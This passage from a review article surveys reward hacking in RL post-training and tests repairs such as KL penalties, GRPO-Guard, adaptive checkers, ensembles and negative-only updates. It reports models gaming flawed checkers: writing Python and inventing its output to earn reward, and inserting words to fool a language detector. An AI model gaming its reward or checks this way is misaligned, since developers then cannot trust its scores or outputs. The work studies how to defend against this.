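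Egashira and colleagues compared random and systematic checker errors on the same arithmetic problems. When the checker accepted 20% of wrong answers at random, training was slower but ended at a similar level. When it accepted every answer containing the word "python", first-attempt accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker. The models had learned to write Python code and then invent its output. In one example, the model reported −33.054 when the correct result was 79.637.

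Rewarding the word "Certainly" did much less damage than rewarding "Python", leaving accuracy at 64.3%. The models put "Certainly" in front of otherwise normal working, so the main harm was that every output soon passed and learning stopped. "Python" appeared alongside a bad method for arithmetic, so rewarding the word also rewarded the method.

Wrongly rejecting answers was less harmful, even when the checker did so systematically. In an extreme case, it rejected every answer in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic. The other model, OLMo, inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. Both models got around the ban on English, but they still had to get the arithmetic right to earn the reward.

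Dividing checker errors into random and systematic is therefore too simple. The dangerous errors are those that a policy can trigger at will, with outputs that are worse than the ones they replace. The access-control checker that lacked a rule made the same mistakes every time, but it did no measurable harm. Gupta and Joshi describe an intermediate case from Zhu and Kang, who replaced correct reference answers with a model's own wrong ones. Accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong references grew, by 1.5 points when 10% were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. These errors were attached to particular questions, and the policy had no general trick to learn from them.

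The result also depends on how many of the rewarded answers are wrong at the start. Moya and colleagues varied this share in simulations of a simple choice task. When it was 10%, reward and correctness rose together. At 30%, correctness rose at first and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the start. In the 30% case, a developer who stopped checking correctness after the early gains would have missed the decline.

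Real checkers make both kinds of error, and Plesner and colleagues state that their random reversals do not represent persistent blind spots. They also trained their model with language models that predicted the test results instead of running the tests. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the model's best score was 87.1%, close to the 90.0% it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, its score peaked at 70.4%, then fell to 65.2% while the scores given by the judge kept rising. The team did only one run per judge and did not identify an exploit, but the second run shows a widening gap between reward and true score, which their experiments with random errors could not produce.

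## Repairs tested across domains

Researchers proposed most of these repairs before they had training runs to test them on. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) lists ten defences against reward hacking and calls for experiments that provoke the problem and test the remedies. Three are for systems that might learn how their reward works or tamper with it, which an image or crystal generator cannot do. Later work has tried the other seven in some form.

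One repair is to cap the reward. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) warned that a cap removes extreme payoffs but doesn't stop a cleaning robot from closing its eyes so that it sees no dirt. Prakash and colleagues' crystal runs fit this warning. Their cap ended the exploit that relied on impossible energies, but the policy switched to another that needed only the maximum capped reward.

Trip wires are deliberate weak points that a system working as intended would not exploit. In the original proposal, exploiting one would stop the system immediately. Guo and colleagues used theirs only to count shortcuts. Rangapur and colleagues used careful engineering, another proposed repair, to fix many faults in their transcription reward before training, but they did not foresee that the policy would remove all formatting.

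A fourth proposal was to train a reward model in advance and then freeze it so that the policy could not influence it. This is now common, but in Fu and colleagues' experiments, frozen classifiers gave worse results than retrained ones on all three tasks.

Another suggestion on the list is to make learned rewards resist adversarial examples, for instance by retraining on them. Retraining worked partly for AlexNet and not at all for the handwritten-digit classifier. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* applies the same idea to models that score text. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) instead makes small changes to both the picture and the reward model's parameters, to flatten narrow peaks in the score. This would probably not remove a broad bias, such as higher scores for saturated colours.

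The last two proposals, rewards that adapt to the policy and combinations of several rewards, have more direct tests, described below. The most common repair today, which is not on the list, constrains the policy without changing the checker.

### What a KL penalty protects

The clearest evidence for the KL penalty comes from two image generators that Liu and colleagues trained on the detector reward. The generators scored equally but differed greatly in picture quality. In *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?*, Zhang and Liu (2026) compared the published versions prompt by prompt. They generated 32 pictures for each of 553 prompts and counted a picture as correct if it earned the full detector reward.

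On average, 91% of pictures were correct with the penalty and 92% without it. Without the penalty, every picture had the same pale background, and different starting noise led to almost identical compositions. The success rate also fell by more than 10 percentage points on ten prompts without the penalty, compared with one prompt with it. For "a white sandwich", the success rate was 28% before training, 84% after training with the penalty and 3% after training without it.

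The penalty also blocks changes that would raise the reward. For "a purple bear", the starting model draws a toy, which the detector labels a teddy bear and rejects. The model trained with the penalty kept drawing toys and never passed, while the model trained without it learned to draw an animal and always passed. A toy bear is arguably a fair answer, so here the penalty preserved a reasonable picture that the detector wrongly rejected. The penalty did more harm with "a brown orange", where the model trained with it kept drawing orange-colored fruit and the other drew a dried slice.

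Even with the penalty, the measured diversity of pictures for the same prompt fell by a third, from 0.36 to 0.24, partly because failed pictures vary more than correct ones.

An ordinary KL penalty does little to discourage a loss of variety. Suppose 30% of the starting model's pictures have detailed backgrounds, and the policy stops making these but changes nothing else. The divergence is ln(1/0.7), or 0.36, compared with 2.8 for raising an exploit from 1 in 1,000 outputs to half of them. The DDRL method reverses the comparison and measures the divergence from real pictures to the policy. This divergence is infinite if the policy never produces something that occurs in the real pictures. According to *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, DDRL's tests took over a million hours of processor time and included 10,000 human evaluations.

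The strength of the penalty is hard to set. *Finite Difference Flow Optimization for RL Post-Training of Text-to-Image Models* (2026) reports a tradeoff between the variety of the pictures and how well they match prompts and preferences. In *The Image as Its Own Reward*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured a text accuracy of 0.80 after training with the penalty and 0.91 without it, whereas Liu and colleagues reached 0.92 with it. Different coefficients or training lengths could explain the gap between the two teams' results with the penalty, since Liu and colleagues found that it slows training.

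*GARDO* (2025) attributes the slowness to the starting model usually being far from the best policy, so that staying close to it holds back useful learning too. *GARDO* therefore applies the penalty mainly where the reward is uncertain. This should help with outputs that can be detected as unfamiliar to the reward model, but not with outputs it scores wrongly with high confidence.

Developers can also avoid training and use the checker to pick the best of several pictures from the untrained model. The generator stays unchanged, so it cannot collapse into one style, but it has to make several pictures for each one used. In Zhang and Liu's tests, on five of six kinds of prompt, choosing from eight pictures recovered 90% of the gain from training. On prompts about spatial relations, it recovered only 41%, and even choosing from 128 did not match a single picture from the trained model. The same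 detector made all these judgements, so they don't show how the selected pictures compare in quality.

### Limits on the size of an update

GRPO also restrains individual updates through clipping. The algorithm divides an output's probability under the new policy by its probability under the old one. Once this ratio leaves a narrow band around 1, the update stops pushing it further from 1.

Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-Guard*, found that half of this restraint failed in image generators. At each step from noise to picture, the generator draws the next version from a normal distribution. If an update shifts the distribution's mean by Δμ, the logarithm of the ratio is on average

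−‖Δμ‖² / (2σ²Δ*t*)

where σ sets the amount of noise and Δ*t* is the length of the step. This is negative whatever the direction of the shift, so ratios tend to fall below 1. In the team's measurements, none exceeded the upper limit, which is the one that should restrain updates towards high-scoring pictures.

GRPO-Guard corrects the shift and rescales the ratios so that the band has a similar effect at every step. It also evens out the size of the updates, reducing the variation between steps from about twentyfold to about 2.5-fold. The team judged the pictures by three learned scores that were not part of the reward. The table shows the average of these scores, scaled so that the untrained model is 1.00. None of the runs used a KL penalty.

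| Generator and reward | Reward score, ordinary training | Reward score, GRPO-Guard | Other scores, ordinary training | Other scores, GRPO-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, detector | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, OCR | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5, PickScore | 23.1 | 23.3 | 1.16 | 1.20 |
| Flux.1, detector | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.88 | 1.02 |
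| Flux.1, OCR | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 1.02 |

With GRPO-Guard, the other scores were higher at similar rewards in all five comparisons. But for Stable Diffusion on the detector reward, it prevented only about a third of the loss. The guarded runs also used a lower learning rate, which may account for some of the benefit.

In the PickScore row, ordinary training raised the composite to 1.16, yet the pictures had distorted bodies and nearly identical faces, so the team needed people as well as scores to judge them. For the detector and OCR rewards, people compared 100 pairs of pictures from GRPO-Guard and ordinary training, and clearly preferred GRPO-Guard's for image quality and overall. The comparison did not include pictures from the untrained model, so it does not show that training improved the pictures.

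The supplement to *GRPO-Guard* reports a further test on the OCR reward, in which adding a KL penalty slowed ordinary training substantially. With the penalty added to both, GRPO-Guard did better than ordinary training, so the two restraints can work together. Neither changes which outputs the checker scores too highly, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot remove exploits caused by the reward itself. *GDRO* (2026), which trains on pictures generated in advance, also reports that its method resists reward hacking better than competing methods but does not fully prevent it.

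### Updating the checker during training

A checker is harder to exploit if it learns from the policy's mistakes. Fu and colleagues used this approach for robots, and Kieto's retrained world model is similar. Mao and colleagues adapted the idea to image generators in a method called Adv-GRPO.

They used a stronger image generator, Qwen-Image, to make eight reference pictures for each prompt. During training on PickScore, they compared the average score of the policy's pictures with that of the reference pictures. If the policy's average was higher, they took this as a sign of reward hacking and retrained the last two layers of PickScore's vision component to minimise

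−log *R*(reference picture) − log(1 − *R*(policy's picture))

averaged over both sets, where *R* is the score. This raises the scores of reference pictures and lowers those of the policy's pictures, including any that earned their scores through an exploit.

An OCR program with a fixed formula can't learn in this way. For the OCR reward, the team therefore left the checker unchanged and added a second score:

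reward = λ × text score + (1 − λ) × similarity to a reference picture

The results under the OCR reward are thus evidence for adding a second measurement rather than for updating the checker. Text accuracy was 0.91 with both Adv-GRPO and ordinary training, but trained evaluators preferred the look of Adv-GRPO's pictures in 85.3% of comparisons between the two. Compared with the untrained generator, Adv-GRPO was preferred for matching the prompt in 77.6% of comparisons, but its pictures looked slightly worse, so the repair undid most but not all of the damage to appearance.

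The PickScore runs do test an updated checker. Evaluators preferred Adv-GRPO's image quality to that of ordinary training in 70% of comparisons, although the PickScores were almost the same (22.78 against 22.82). Adv-GRPO's image quality was still lower than before training. The policy's pictures also scored higher than the reference pictures throughout the run, which the team itself treats as a warning sign.

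Such a checker learns to recognise the reference pictures rather than good pictures in general, so the result depends on whether the references have the qualities the designers want. In another experiment, the team trained a small classifier on top of DINO, a general image model, to tell reference pictures from the generator's. With ordinary references, evaluators preferred the appearance of the trained generator's pictures to that of the original's in 72.4% of comparisons. With anime references, the same method made the generator produce anime.

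Updating the checker can also make training less stable, because the meaning of a score changes as the policy learns. Mao and colleagues report steadily rising rewards and no such instability. But *AdvDMD* (2026), which also uses a classifier of real and generated pictures as a GRPO reward, describes reward signals that were unstable and poorly calibrated during training. The classifier also needs enough updates to keep up with the generator, which adds computation. In the DINO runs, Mao and colleagues updated the classifier ten times for each generator update.

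### Combining checkers

How a developer combines checkers' scores matters as much as how many checkers there are. If honest work scores 0.6 on each of three checkers and an exploit scores 1.0, 1.0 and 0.1, the exploit has the higher average, 0.7 against 0.6. If the reward is the lowest of the three scores, the exploit gets only 0.1 and honest work still gets 0.6. But taking the lowest score also penalizes good work that any one checker wrongly rejects. If each of three pass-or-fail checkers independently rejects 10% of good outputs, together they reject about 27%.

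Combining checkers also makes exploits rarer, since an exploit has to get past more of them. In the growth calculation from the theory section, though, an exploit that is 20 times rarer at the start needs only about four more steps to become as common as honest work. Real training may never sample such a rare exploit, so the benefit can be larger than a four-step delay.

*GRPO-Guard* cites two 2023 papers on ensembles, which are groups of reward models that score the same output. According to their titles, ensembles are a partial remedy. The first is *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, and the second, *Helping or Herding?*, has a subtitle saying that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

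Image training shows a similar pattern. *AR-GRPO* (2025) combines rewards for matching the prompt, image quality and realism. Leaving out either the quality or the realism reward clearly lowered the results, but the realism reward also limited the improvement in quality while preserving variety. When Mao and colleagues trained a generator on both PickScore and OCR, text accuracy reached 0.91, but PickScore fell slightly, from 21.70 before training to 21.60.

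Combining checkers can't correct an error that they all share. Hong and colleagues' artifact score helped because it measured a quality that their other rewards missed, even when combined. A second object detector would probably have added much less. Developers should therefore choose an extra checker for the known failures it catches rather than for its average accuracy.

### Using a checker only to reject

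Many checks test only a necessary condition. A timetable must not put one teacher in two rooms at once, but it may meet that condition and still be useless. A developer can let such a check lower a reward but never raise it, as Shen and colleagues did with their factor for surplus boxes. The policy then earns no extra reward for passing the check.

*Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further and never directly reinforces an accepted output. Its only test outside code and mathematics used logic puzzles about who lives in which house. The checker tested whether an answer had the right format and used permitted values, but not whether it fit the clues. Every answer it rejected was wrong, but so were 73% of those it accepted from an untrained model with 4 billion parameters.

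Their method, NOPO, makes rejected answers less likely. For each one, it compares the current log-probability with that under the starting model and calls the difference Δ. The strength of the push is

2 / (1 + *e*^(−βΔ))

With the team's setting of β = 0.1, this value is 1 at the start, 0.54 when Δ reaches −10 and 0.01 at −50. The method therefore nearly stops pushing down an answer once it has become much less likely.

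Making wrong answers rarer does not determine what the policy produces instead. NOPO therefore multiplies the push by the fraction of the group that passed. If 4 of 16 answers pass, each of the 12 rejected answers gets a quarter of the full push. If none passes, NOPO skips the group, since there is no evidence that the policy can do better on that puzzle.

NOPO raised the share of puzzles that the 4-billion-parameter model solved in at least one of 16 attempts from 71.25% to 79.37%. The share reached 74.38% under GRPO and 75.00% when accepted answers were given a tenth of the normal weight. NOPO also did best with an 8-billion-parameter model, reaching 66.25%, compared with 60.62% under GRPO and 59.38% with the reduced weight. The percentages fit a set of 160 puzzles, so NOPO's lead over GRPO with the smaller model was about eight puzzles. The team trained and tested on the same puzzles,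 although the training never used the correct answers.

The team's tests on code and mathematics show NOPO's weaknesses. On one set of programming problems, the first attempt was right 26.87% of the time under NOPO and 37.23% under GRPO, so NOPO mainly helps a user who can try many answers and recognise a correct one. It also needs a checker that catches many mistakes. When a language model checked mathematical solutions and found only 9% to 13% of the wrong ones, NOPO did about as well as GRPO. Long training runs could make the policy's outputs increasingly random, so the team kept the last version saved before this happened.

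The method doesn't prevent exploits either. It never penalizes an exploit that always passes, but it penalizes honest attempts whenever they fail. On the programming problems, this flaw did not outweigh the benefit, since the share of accepted programs that were wrong fell from 20.7% to 16.6% under NOPO but rose under GRPO.

### Whether patching can keep up

Every repair so far leaves some errors in place. One argument is that patching them must eventually fail, because training searches for the highest score and an exploit may earn it. In that case, the intended behaviour is only a good solution that the search reaches first, and each patch blocks one route from there to a higher score. Systems that take more actions in more complicated settings have far more routes than people can list, and the computing power behind the search grows faster than people's capacity to patch.

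On this view, even an updated checker is at a disadvantage, because the policy can collect scores without limit, while new information about what the designers want must come from people or expensive measurements.

In several recorded cases, repairing one failure led to another. When Krcah replaced his first measure of jumping, he got creatures that kicked a foot into the air. After physicists patched their carbon model, the next run violated a different physical law. Capping the crystal reward moved the exploit elsewhere, and so did the later repair of abstaining on doubtful compounds. Rewarding likely replies stopped one-word answers but produced endless repetition.

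Other patches kept working for as long as anyone tested them. Shen and colleagues' box factor kept outputs short and improved detection. The final crystal guard kept single-element structures rare, and the upper limit of the likelihood band stopped the repetition. Training with the renaming test produced no visible gap between the two scores.

To succeed, these patches only had to last for one training run, even if a longer search would defeat them. A policy may never produce an exploit that remains open, or its honest work may improve before the exploit can spread, as in some of Egashira and colleagues' runs.

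The evidence on stronger optimisation is mixed. Larger groups of samples made the single-element exploit more common, and GPT-5 mini produced more lists at high effort than at medium effort. But larger models hacked less in Yao and colleagues' experiments, and in Gao and colleagues' experiments larger policies did not reach the peak in true reward much sooner. The patches that held were mostly tested on small models trained for at most a few thousand steps, so these results do not refute a prediction about much stronger systems. A developer who switches to a larger model or a longer run should test the patch again.

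The table compares the main repairs.

| Repair | Error addressed | Evidence | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Harmful drift away from the starting model | Same detector score with much better image quality (Liu and colleagues) | Slows training, blocks some useful changes, and variety still falls |
| GRPO-Guard | Unrestrained updates towards high-scoring pictures | Other scores higher in five of five comparisons, and people preferred the pictures (Wang and colleagues) | Leaves the reward's own errors in place |
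| Updating the checker | High scores for outputs the checker has not learned to judge | Better final positions on three of three robot tasks (Fu and colleagues) | Can make rewards unstable, and may reward resemblance to the references |
| Adding a different checker | Qualities the first checker ignores | People preferred the look of the pictures in 85.3% of comparisons under the OCR reward (Mao and colleagues) | Shared blind spots remain, and the weights are hard to balance |
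| Learning only from rejections | False acceptances | 79.37% of logic puzzles solved within 16 attempts, against 74.38% under GRPO (Xu and colleagues) | Weaker first attempts, little benefit if the checker misses most errors, and instability in long runs |
| Capping the reward | Extreme scores | Ended the exploit that relied on impossible energies (Prakash and colleagues) | Exploits that need only full marks remain |
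| Penalising outputs the checker cannot judge | Unreliable scores in unfamiliar cases | Single-element crystals almost disappeared (Prakash and colleagues) | Also rejects good outputs that are new |
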